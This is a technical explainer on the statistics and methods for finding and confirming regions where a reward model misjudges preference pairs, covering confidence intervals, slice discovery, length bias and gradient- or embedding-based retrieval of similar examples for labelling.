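Even perfect labels leave sampling error. If a reward model gets 12 of 20 gold pairs right, its measured accuracy is 60%, but another 20 pairs would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval shows the range of true accuracies that are compatible with the result. For a measured accuracy p̂ on n pairs, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

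with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 out of 20, it runs from 39% to 78%. The model could be worse than guessing or better than three-quarters accurate.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable when n is small or accuracy is high. If the model gets all 20 pairs right, this formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both in simulations and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. With 100 items, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The software presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

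A perfect score does not show that the true error rate is zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent pairs is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when e is about 3%, so a perfect score on 100 pairs is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. When there are no errors in n pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

These calculations assume that pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt are not, because a model that misreads the prompt may get all of them wrong. If each prompt has m pairs whose results have correlation ρ, then n pairs are equivalent to only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With four pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, 100 pairs are equivalent to 40 independent ones. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) ran repeated trials with the same prompts,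 and accounting for the correlation typically made its intervals about four times as wide.

### How many pairs a region needs

To find a failure region, a developer has to show that accuracy there is lower than elsewhere. Let p₀ be the overall accuracy, which we assume is known exactly for simplicity, p₁ the lower accuracy in the region, and n the number of gold examples in the region. If the region's true accuracy were also p₀, its measured accuracy would fall below p₀ − 1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) only about 2.5% of the time, so we count a result below this threshold as a visible deficit.

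The measured accuracy in the region varies around p₁. For it to fall below the threshold with 80% probability, p₁ must lie at least 0.84 of its own standard errors below it. Solving for n gives

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The last column of the table covers the harder case of comparing two regions of equal size when neither accuracy is known in advance.

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the region | Pairs for a 50% chance of seeing the deficit | Pairs for an 80% chance | Pairs per region when comparing two |
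|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 73 | 157 | 326 |
| 85% | 75% | 49 | 114 | 247 |
| 95% | 85% | 19 | 53 | 138 |

A region therefore needs roughly 50 to 160 gold pairs before a 10-point deficit is likely to show up, and more if the developer checks many regions and has to allow for chance findings. Wrong labels also raise the number because they shrink the measured deficit. In the middle row, 5% wrong labels reduce the deficit from 10 points to 9 and raise the requirement from 114 pairs to 160, while 10% wrong labels raise it to 224.

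Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose a new version gets 25 pairs right that the old one got wrong, and gets 10 wrong that the old one got right. On 300 pairs, its accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9. If each version had kept its accuracy but been tested on a separate set of 300 pairs, the interval would run from −1 to 11. Arawjo recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Using one set to compare many versions creates a different problem, overfitting.

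Cheap machine labels can make estimates from the gold set more precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo adapts to small samples, has a language model judge many pairs and uses the gold pairs to estimate and correct the model's bias. With enough machine-labelled pairs and a suitable weight on them, the variance falls to about 1 − ρ² times its value with the gold pairs alone, where ρ is the correlation between machine and human results. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4. At that level, about 69 gold pairs with machine labels added would give the same precision as 114 gold pairs alone.

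### Random or stratified construction

A random sample contains each kind of request in proportion to its share of use. If a region makes up 5% of requests, a developer needs about 2,280 random pairs to get 114 from it. With a stratified sample, the developer chooses the number of pairs from each region in advance.

The next table compares the two designs for 300 gold pairs, assuming 75% accuracy in a region with 5% of requests and 85% accuracy elsewhere.

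| Design | Pairs from the region | Margin of error in the region | Margin of error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 15 | ±22 points | ±4.1 points |
| Stratified | 114 | ±8 points | ±4.9 points |

Stratification makes the estimate for the region far more precise and the overall estimate slightly less precise. The developer has to weight each region's accuracy by its share of requests to estimate overall accuracy. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 81%, while the true figure is 84.5%.

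A developer can stratify only by features known before labelling, such as the task category or the length of the answers. If the reward model fails on a kind of request that nobody has thought of, only the randomly drawn pairs are likely to include any examples, and only a few. With a few hundred gold pairs, a sensible compromise is to draw some at random and the rest from two or three regions that already look suspicious.

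## What counts as a region where a reward model fails

A labelling loop relies on the reward model's errors recurring on similar pairs, and a single error can't show that they do. A reward model that scores the wrong answer higher on one question about a Python function may do the same on most debugging questions, or it may rank the answers to the next fifty correctly.

A reward model can have low confidence in a pair without failing on it. If it gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.52, it ranked the pair correctly. When two answers are almost equally good, a good reward model should give a probability near 0.5.

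A developer can define groups of examples before looking at any results, for instance by task type or language. Language is a sensible choice because language models acting as judges often default to middling scores in lower-resource languages, according to earlier evidence cited in *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors. The developer can also start from the errors and look for what they have in common. This may reveal a problem nobody had thought of, but the errors that suggested a group are poor evidence that the reward model is weak on that group.

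### A definition

Let err be the reward model's error rate on all pairs and err(G) its error rate on a group G. The group is a failure region if

err(G) ≥ err + ε,

where ε is a margin chosen in advance, and if G contains enough gold pairs to tell such a gap from chance. For a 10-point margin, that means roughly 50 to 160 pairs, as calculated above. The group also needs a description that someone can apply to a new pair without knowing whether the model got it right. Otherwise "the pairs the model gets wrong" would qualify, with an error rate of 100%.

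*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares a group with the whole population in this way. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead compares it with the rest of the population and sets the margin at 10 points. The choice matters for large groups because the gap between a group's error rate and the overall rate is 1 − s times its gap to the rest, where s is the group's share of all pairs. For example, a group with 40% of the pairs and an error rate 10 points above the rest is 6 points above the overall rate.

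### Discovering groups from the errors

The simplest method is to embed the gold pairs the model got wrong, cluster the embeddings and read each cluster. But a cluster of errors doesn't show how many similar pairs the model got right. Suppose the model gets 45 of 300 gold pairs wrong and the largest cluster holds 12 coding questions. If 80 of the 300 pairs are about coding, the error rate on coding is 12/80, or 15%, the same as the overall rate.

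Researchers call this task slice discovery, where a slice is a group of examples that share some attribute. *HiBug2* (2025) describes two approaches. Some methods cluster the examples and then describe the clusters, while others tag every example and then group by tag. Skywork's five attributes would allow the second approach.

Domino clusters first. It embeds each example and fits a model that assumes every example belongs to one hidden slice. The fit favours slices that make this product large:

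P(slice) · P(embedding | slice) · [P(label | slice) · P(prediction | slice)]^γ.

With γ = 0, the method groups examples by content alone. A larger γ favours slices whose members share the same kind of error. Domino then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches each slice. The order of the two answers in a preference pair is arbitrary, so a version for reward models could replace the label and prediction with whether the model got the pair right.

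Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with images, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each containing a known weak group. The groups were weak because they were rare, because the model relied on a cue that only correlated with the right answer, or because their labels were unusually noisy. Domino found the known group in only 36% of settings, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A few dozen errors from a small gold set would give it much less data than it had in these tests.

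A group is useful only if someone can say what it contains. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images from an object-detection task. The students described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers checked each description on a new sample of matching images. They counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 points less accurate on those images than on the object in general.

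| Source of the 20 images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice-discovery method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The researchers accepted samples as small as 15 images, which have a margin of error of over 20 points, so some of these verdicts may be wrong.

How well a description fitted the images barely predicted whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors within a group even when the model handles the rest of the group well. Three students who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

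Similar work on language models is newer. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person check whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice, and tests this on toxicity classification. How broad a group should be is also unsettled. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours narrow groups because a broad one can hide several distinct failures, but in a small gold set, narrow groups soon have too few examples to test.

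### Chance findings among many groups

Suppose a developer sorts 2,000 gold pairs into 50 groups of 40, and the reward model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 points. By chance alone, the lowest of the 50 measured accuracies will be about 65% on average, or 26 correct out of 40. About four groups will score 70% or less and so appear to meet a 10-point margin, although no failure region exists.

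A stricter threshold would remove most false alarms but also most real findings. To keep the chance of any false alarm below about 5%, the developer could flag only groups with 23 or fewer correct answers. A group with a true accuracy of 65% would score that low only about one time in five. For discovered groups, the right threshold is unclear because a clustering method selects from far more than 50 possible groups.

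The remedy is to treat a low score as a hypothesis and test it on fresh labels. The developer keeps the group's description unchanged, draws new pairs that fit it without looking at the model's verdicts, and has people label them. By the formula used for the gold set, 63 pairs give about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point deficit. In the next table, five of the 50 groups have a true accuracy of 65%, and the developer counts 70% or less as a failure in both the first test and the retest.

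| True accuracy | Groups | Fail on 40 gold pairs | Fail again on 63 fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 | About 4 | About 3 |
| 80% | 45 | About 4 | About 0.1 |

Half of the groups flagged by the first test are false alarms, but nearly all of those that remain after the second test are real. Testing all eight groups takes about 500 labels, so a developer with a small budget may have to test only the two or three that matter most.

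### Wrong labels and confident errors

Fresh labels don't help if they contain the same mistakes as the old ones. Wrong labels are often concentrated in certain kinds of question, as Land and Bikel's audit showed. Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time on every kind of question, but 20% of the gold labels are wrong for one kind and 3% for the others. Its measured accuracy would be 74% on that kind and about 88% on the others. If the same annotators label the fresh pairs under the same instructions, the new labels will probably seem to confirm a failure region that doesn't exist.

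An error made with high confidence is especially hard to interpret. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.03, the model may have a serious blind spot, or the label may be wrong. Asking other models is a weak way to check which. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, at judging whether answers met written criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong according to the human labels, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the models' errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

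Either shared blind spots or wrong human labels could produce this pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch studied judgements of single criteria, so the figures may differ for preference pairs. Every apparent error still needs a recheck, even when several models agree.

### Biases that cut across every topic

Reward models often favour long answers, and comparing topics won't reveal this bias if it affects every topic equally. Suppose that on every topic the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and the model is right 95% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is. Its accuracy is then 77.5% on every topic.

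| Group | Share of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any single topic | Varies | 77.5% |
| The longer answer is better | 50% | 95% |
| The shorter answer is better | 50% | 60% |
| The model prefers the longer answer | 67.5% | 70% |
| The model prefers the shorter answer | 32.5% | 92% |

The pairs whose shorter answer is better form a clear failure region, with accuracy 17.5 points below average. But the developer can't search for them among unlabelled pairs, because finding them requires knowing which answer is better. The pairs in which the model prefers the longer answer are easy to find, but accuracy on them is only 7 points below average.

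The bias also helps the model when the longer answer is better, so the error rate alone can't identify it. A more direct test changes the length or style of an answer while keeping its substance, then checks whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) combines such counterfactual checks with proposed explanations of a reward model's preferences. From 50 pairs, it identified six possible biases, including biases towards redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these biases made three reward models more robust to superficial cues. *BiasScope* (2026), which studies language models as judges, also separates finding biases from validating them. It alters test pairs, collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes, has a second model suggest biases, and then tests whether those biases have a significant effect.

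These biases remain common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five strong reward models, as well as preferences for the styles of particular language models. More labels aren't always the best remedy. The same paper reduced some of the simpler biases by adjusting a trained model with very little labelled data. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the final layer that produces the score and reports better results than two methods that require further training.

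### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reward model can also get a gold pair right for a reason that will fail on other pairs. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that human experts preferred. The experts gave four reasons, including that the other answer exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. o3 gave three of these reasons. The smaller o3-mini gave none of them and instead cited the preferred answer's emojis and its heading, which labelled the ads as under 100 characters.

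To measure this across many pairs, Wang and colleagues split the experts' explanations into separate points. Another language model matched each point to at most one of the reasons the tested model gave. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that have a match. The best of 19 models scored only about 40%, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy.

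Training only for correct verdicts made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, while the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding correct verdicts only to the extent that the reasons matched the experts' raised consistency to 37%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, compared with 70.0% for the version trained on verdicts alone.

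The measure is limited because a model may give a valid reason that the experts didn't mention, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined its choice. A Bradley-Terry reward model writes no reasons at all, so a developer can only infer them from its scores.

When a reward model judges pairs correctly for bad reasons, a group can look safer than it is. If o3-mini relies on headings and emojis, it would probably fail when the well-formatted answer breaks the length limit. A gold set with few such pairs would show high accuracy on requests with length limits despite this problem. For a group that matters, a developer should therefore include pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one.

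### Whether every error matters

Even a confirmed failure region may do little harm when developers use the reward model to train a language model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed the effect of wrong scores on policy-gradient training, the usual family of algorithms for this step. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's probability doesn't directly favour any other answer, training pushes answer y up at the rate

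π(y) · (r(y) − V).

Here π(y) is the probability that the language model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and V is the average score of the language model's answers. An error has little effect if the answer is very rare or if its score stays below V.

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Harmful, because the language model may learn the bad answer |
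| A common bad answer scores above average but below the best answer | Harmful, because it can slow training |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below average | Benign, unless the answer is among the best |
| A very rare answer gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A common, mediocre answer gets a low score | Sometimes beneficial |

The last row is surprising. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the language model gives the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best answer 0.1% of the time, V is about −0.82. The push is then 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.0018 for the best one, a ratio of 89 to 1. As the mediocre answer becomes more common, V rises towards 0.8, until the best answer scores only about 0.2 above it. This slows the language model's learning of the best answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily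 long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids the delay.

They use the theory to modify pairwise accuracy so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if the rejected answer scores below V. If V is 1.0, scoring the rejected answer 0.6 and the preferred answer 0.2 doesn't count as an error, but scoring them 1.8 and 1.2 does.

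Shang and colleagues tested the modified measure by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of true human preferences. The modified measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the largest improvement. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a failure region based on this measure alone.

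Whether a region counts as a failure also depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-N selection, even a rare overrated answer can do harm, because it may appear among the N candidates. In policy-gradient training, an error that is harmless for one language model can harm another that gives the overrated answer more often. A developer choosing between two confirmed regions can start with the one where bad answers score above the current language model's average, and check again when the language model changes.

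## Finding unlabelled examples similar to known failures

A developer who searches for more examples from a chosen failure region assumes that examples near a known error tend to share its cause. This requires examples that are close together in the embedding space to have properties in common, an intuition that *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes as the basis of several data-selection methods. Nearby examples usually do share topic and language. The shared properties must also include the one that caused the error. Whether they do depends on the failure, and a developer can check this only with labels.

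### How nearest-neighbour search works

Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, describe a typical setup for text classification, which works the same way for preference pairs:

1. The developer embeds every example in the pool, which is slow but only has to happen once.
2. A program arranges the embeddings in an index, so that a search doesn't have to compare the error with every example. Approximate indexes can search a billion items in milliseconds.
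3. The search ranks candidates by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.
4. The developer keeps the k candidates with the highest similarity. Lesci and Vlachos use k = 50.
5. The developer merges the results for all the errors and removes duplicates.

If an error has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), a candidate at (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 and one at (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.36. With k = 1, the search returns the first candidate. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

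### What to embed

Liu and colleagues leave the two answers out of the embedding, so their search finds errors caused by the topic more easily than errors caused by features of the answers. The reward model preferred the long answer in the invented Python pair, perhaps because it is bad at judging Python code, or perhaps because it favours long answers on every topic.

The search works well if the reward model is bad at judging Python code. Suppose the model errs on 40% of debugging questions and on 20% of the whole pool. The conversations nearest to a known debugging failure are other debugging questions, so labelling 1,000 of them finds about 400 errors, compared with about 200 from labelling 1,000 random conversations.

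The same search doesn't help if the cause is length. The length-biased model in the earlier example errs on 22.5% of pairs on every topic, so 1,000 debugging questions contain about 225 errors, the same as 1,000 random pairs. The model errs on 40% of pairs where the shorter answer is better, but those pairs may be about recipes or tax law, far from the Python question in the embedding space.

The attributes in the embedding can help a little. If they record that the user wants a brief explanation, the search will return more requests for brevity, where the shorter answer is more often better. If the shorter answer were better in 70% of the retrieved pairs instead of half, the error rate would be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or 29.5%.

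Adding the text of both answers to the embedding may not solve the problem, because both are about Python, so the topic can still dominate. A developer could instead embed each answer separately, together with the prompt, and subtract one embedding from the other. Much of what the answers share, including the topic, would cancel out, leaving differences in length, format or tone. For an unlabelled pair, the developer would subtract the embedding of the lower-scoring answer from that of the higher-scoring one, using the reward model's scores. Pairs in the pool whose difference resembles that of a gold error may share its cause. This method is not established and would need testing.

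Another option is to use the reward model's own hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to a score. A general-purpose embedding is computed without the reward model, so it can't show which features of an answer raise its score. The reward model's final layer multiplies the last hidden state h by weights w to get the score, r = w · h. The hidden state therefore contains whatever determines the score, but it also contains much about topic and wording that barely affects it.

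### Comparing examples by their effect on training

The gradient of a model's loss on an example measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step that reduces the loss on one will usually reduce it on the other. Gradient methods use this similarity to look for examples that would help correct an error, regardless of the examples' topic.

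For a Bradley-Terry reward model, let Δ be the winner's score minus the loser's and ∇Δ the gradient of that difference. A small training step of size η on a new pair i changes the loss on a gold pair g by approximately

−η (1 − p_i)(1 − p_g) ∇Δ_i · ∇Δ_g.

The loss on the gold pair falls most when the model gets both pairs wrong, which makes both factors 1 − p large, and when the two score differences depend on the parameters in similar ways. If the developer looks only at the final layer's weights, ∇Δ is the winner's hidden state minus the loser's. Comparing these gradients is then the subtraction method suggested above, with hidden states instead of general-purpose embeddings.

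The formula needs a label for the new pair, which the developer doesn't have yet. Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the direction of ∇Δ, so training on the new pair can reduce or increase the loss on the gold pair, depending on the new pair's label. A developer could rank unlabelled pairs by the absolute value of the similarity, which shows how relevant a pair is without predicting its label.

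In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) made gradient search practical for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. They started with about 270,000 training examples and a few examples of each target task. They briefly trained the model on a random 5% of the data, because gradients from the untuned model led to worse selections. They then computed every example's gradient at four checkpoints, compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and selected the 5% of examples most similar to the target tasks.

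The table shows the scores of the language model Llama-2-7B after training on 5% of the data. MMLU tests knowledge, TyDiQA tests question answering in several languages, and BBH tests reasoning.

| How the 5% was selected | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| By matching words | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| By hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| By gradients (LESS) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

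Selecting examples by hidden states was worse than selecting at random on all three tests, perhaps because hidden states can match the language of a question instead of the skill it requires. For one Bengali question about a given passage, word matching and hidden states both retrieved Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS retrieved an English question about a passage. Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, though Xia and colleagues could reuse them for new target tasks.

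Later results are more mixed. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared gradients, hidden states and sentence embeddings using the same selection rule. They sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the target examples and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. Closer bands reliably produced a lower loss on the target examples only when distance was measured with gradients. But a lower loss did not always mean better test results. In the closest band, sentence embeddings beat gradients on four of the five tests.

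In a second experiment with 500 to 10,000 training examples, selecting examples by their gradients did best on three of the five tests. Random selection often caught up as the number of examples grew, and with a different pool, the two methods that need less compute matched or beat gradients.

The selection rule also affected the results. The rule from LESS, which ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any target, did badly on three of the five tests. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it may select neighbours of only some targets. Going through the targets in turn and taking the nearest remaining candidate for each worked best when few examples were selected. Skywork's rule should have a similar advantage, since it retrieves neighbours for every gold pair.

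Newer methods are designed to make gradient search use less compute or be more accurate. *LESSER* (2026) uses gradients from the output layer only. On Llama-2-7B, its similarity scores predicted a lower loss on the target examples with an average rank correlation of 0.86, close to that of LESS and far above that of hidden-state similarity. *DeGMatch* (2026) applies gradient matching to long reasoning examples and uses LESS as one of its baselines. All of this work is on language models trained to write answers, so it is only indirect evidence for reward models.

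### Influence functions and mislabelled preferences

There is more direct evidence from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's loss on a trusted set would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They add a correction to the gradient comparison:

influence of example i = −∇L_trusted · H⁻¹ ∇L_i,

where L_trusted is the loss on the trusted set, L_i is the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the example increases the loss on the trusted set, perhaps because its label is wrong.

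In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find biased labels. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer, and trained a reward model on them. Their trusted set contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer was labelled the winner. They then ranked the training pairs by influence and measured the probability that a reversed pair ranked above an unaltered one, where guessing would give 0.5.

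Influence functions scored 0.800. Ranking pairs by their distance from the trusted set in the reward model's hidden states scored 0.582, even with the layer and number of neighbours that gave its best result. For labels reversed to favour flattery, the scores were 0.711 and 0.533. Both methods were tested on finding wrong labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would find unlabelled pairs that the model gets wrong.

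Min and colleagues also tried the method on the original labels. People judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The 34-point difference has a 95% interval of about 22 to 46 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But people judged 38 of the flagged labels to be correct and called the other 15 ties, so flagged labels need to be rechecked rather than automatically reversed.

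The trusted set in this experiment was also weaker than a gold set. The researchers selected it from the ordinary validation data by length, and no experts verified the labels. A set in which the shorter answer always wins helps find labels that favour longer answers, but it can introduce the opposite bias.

This happened when the researchers reversed the labels of the most harmful 9.84% of pairs in the altered training data and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on the trusted set but fell from 45% to 38% on validation pairs with a longer winner. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy was 47% before and 49% after, no better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that influence functions can find suspicious labels, but it is poor evidence that correcting those labels produces a better reward model.

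The method could still detect the reversed labels with only 50 trusted pairs. Using trusted pairs from a different dataset did more damage than using a small set, reducing the score from 0.800 to 0.620.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for a large pool. Computing and compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, so 40 million pairs would take about six months on the same hardware. A developer could instead use embeddings to retrieve a few thousand candidates and compute gradients only for those.

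### Searching only near labelled examples

*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) combines embeddings with active learning in a similar way. Its method, SEALS, limits the candidates for labelling to the neighbours of labelled examples. Uncertainty sampling picks the next examples from these candidates, and the neighbours of each newly labelled example are then added to the candidates.

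The experiments tested SEALS on recognising rare objects in images, using 2,000 labels per object on the two public datasets and 1,500 on the private one. The table gives mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier ranks images of the object above other images.

| Collection | Images in the pool | Share considered by SEALS | Score when searching everything | Score with SEALS |
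|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 640,000 | 6.6% | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| OpenImages | 6.8 million | 0.8% | 0.399 | 0.386 |
| Private collection | 10 billion | About 0.1% | 0.508 | 0.504 |

SEALS saves computing time but not labels, since it does about as well as searching the whole pool with the same number of labels. On ImageNet, choosing images at random gave a score of 0.436 from the whole pool and 0.498 from the neighbours. Uncertainty sampling among the neighbours gave 0.695, so proximity alone accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. Skywork's pipeline retrieves the nearest pairs without checking how confident the reward model is about them, so it may miss a similar gain from uncertainty sampling.

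SEALS worked better for objects whose images form tight clusters, such as monster trucks and blackberries, than for scattered concepts such as "electric blue" and "meal". A reward model's failures on a single topic probably cluster too, but failures caused by a preference for long answers are more scattered, because they can occur on any topic.

Lesci and Vlachos later proposed AnchorAL, an alternative for text. They point out that the candidate set in SEALS keeps growing, and that a search starting from one cluster may never reach the others. In each round, AnchorAL selects ten varied labelled examples per class, retrieves 50 neighbours of each example, and limits the total number of candidates. Across four text-classification tasks, it was faster than SEALS and often produced better classifiers. Both methods search for members of a known class, but a reward model's errors may not have enough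 in common to form a class.

### Testing whether the neighbours are also errors

To test whether the reward model is wrong more often on pairs similar to known failures, a developer can label a random sample of the retrieved pairs and a random sample of the unlabelled pool, then compare the model's error rates on the two samples. The annotators shouldn't know which sample a pair comes from.

Suppose the reward model errs on 35% of the retrieved pairs and 20% of the pool. Labelling 1,000 retrieved pairs would find about 350 errors, while random sampling would take about 1,750 labels to find as many. If the error rate among retrieved pairs were also about 20%, the search would be no better than random sampling at finding errors.

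Detecting a difference between error rates of 35% and 20% with 80% probability takes about 140 labels per sample. With 100 labels per sample, finding 35 errors in one and 20 in the other would give a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 27 percentage points for the difference. The developer can use the labels for training afterwards, so the test adds little labelling work if the project needs more labels anyway.

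The retrieved pairs may have a higher error rate simply because the gold set contains harder questions than the pool. In that case, the neighbours of any gold pair would have a high error rate. A third sample, drawn from the neighbours of gold pairs that the model gets right, can show whether searching near known errors helped. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Sample | Known errors guide the search | Gold set is simply harder |
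|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the pool | 20% | 20% |
| Neighbours of correctly judged gold pairs | 20% | 33% |
| Neighbours of gold errors | 35% | 35% |

In the last column, searching near errors is barely better than searching near any gold pair. Skywork's rule retrieves neighbours of both kinds, so a team that uses it could make this comparison with little extra work.

A rough version of the test needs no new labels. For each gold error, the developer finds the nearest other gold pairs and checks how many the model also gets wrong. If 60 of 300 gold pairs are errors, about 20% of the neighbours would be errors by chance. A much higher share suggests the embedding groups errors together. The developer should leave out neighbours that have the same prompt as the error, because they can make the embedding look better than it is. A result near 20% is less conclusive, because the nearest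 neighbour in such a small set may not be very similar.

### What defeats retrieval

Nearest-neighbour search returns k results even if the pool contains nothing relevant. Skywork's pool is almost entirely in English, so a search for examples similar to a gold error in Swahili might return eight English questions about the same subject. Nayak and colleagues' analysis implies that if the pool lacks the skills the target task needs, no rule based only on matching the targets can guarantee good results. Unusually low similarity scores for an error's nearest neighbours suggest that the pool lacks relevant examples, in which case the developer has to collect or write new pairs.

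Near-copies waste the labelling budget. If all eight neighbours are versions of the same question, eight labels may be little more useful than one. Coleman and colleagues found that selecting the images most likely to show the object worked poorly on the collection of 10 billion images, probably because many of the selected images were near-duplicates. LESS has a similar weakness, since it gives two identical examples the same high score. A developer can skip candidates that are too similar to one already chosen, or give less weight to candidates in crowded parts of the embedding space, as in one of the rules that Nayak and colleagues tested. Near-copies of the gold pairs can also leak the gold set into the training data.

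Some items, called hubs, are close neighbours of almost every other item. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a component that all texts share and a component for the text's own content, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Two unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.5 if their content components are also at right angles. Two related questions have a similarity of (1 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.65, if their content components have a similarity of 0.3. A vague prompt such as "Please improve this" may consist almost entirely of the shared component. Its similarity to every question is then about 1/√2, or 0.71, so it ranks above the related question.

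Subtracting the pool's average embedding from every item removes most of the shared component. The related questions then have a similarity of 0.3 and the unrelated ones 0, while the vague prompt loses its advantage. The developer can find any remaining hubs by counting how many different errors retrieve each pair, and inspect the pairs with the highest counts before paying for labels.

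## Which examples to label next, and who should label them

Retrieval usually returns more pairs than a developer can label, and it covers only failures that the gold set has already revealed. The developer therefore needs a sampling rule, which ranks the candidates for labelling. The table compares six rules, using Δ for the difference between the reward model's scores for a pair's two answers.

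| Rule | What the developer labels first | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of gold errors | Pairs most similar to a known error | Confident errors that resemble known ones | Failures with no example in the gold set |
| Low confidence | Pairs with Δ closest to 0 | Pairs the model can't decide | Confident errors |
| Unsettled near-ties | Pairs for which the sign of Δ is least certain | Undecided pairs that more labels could settle | Errors the model makes with a narrow margin of error |
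| Disagreement | Pairs that several reward models judge differently | Pairs that the training data doesn't settle | Errors that all the models share |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike any labelled so far | Neglected parts of the pool | Errors in well-covered parts of the pool |
| Generated failures | New answers written to get a wrong score | Errors with no example in the pool | Errors the generator can't produce |

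### Low confidence and confident errors

The low-confidence rule is the uncertainty sampling that Lewis and Gale used on news stories. It finds errors well if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Errors are then most common where confidence is near 0.5.
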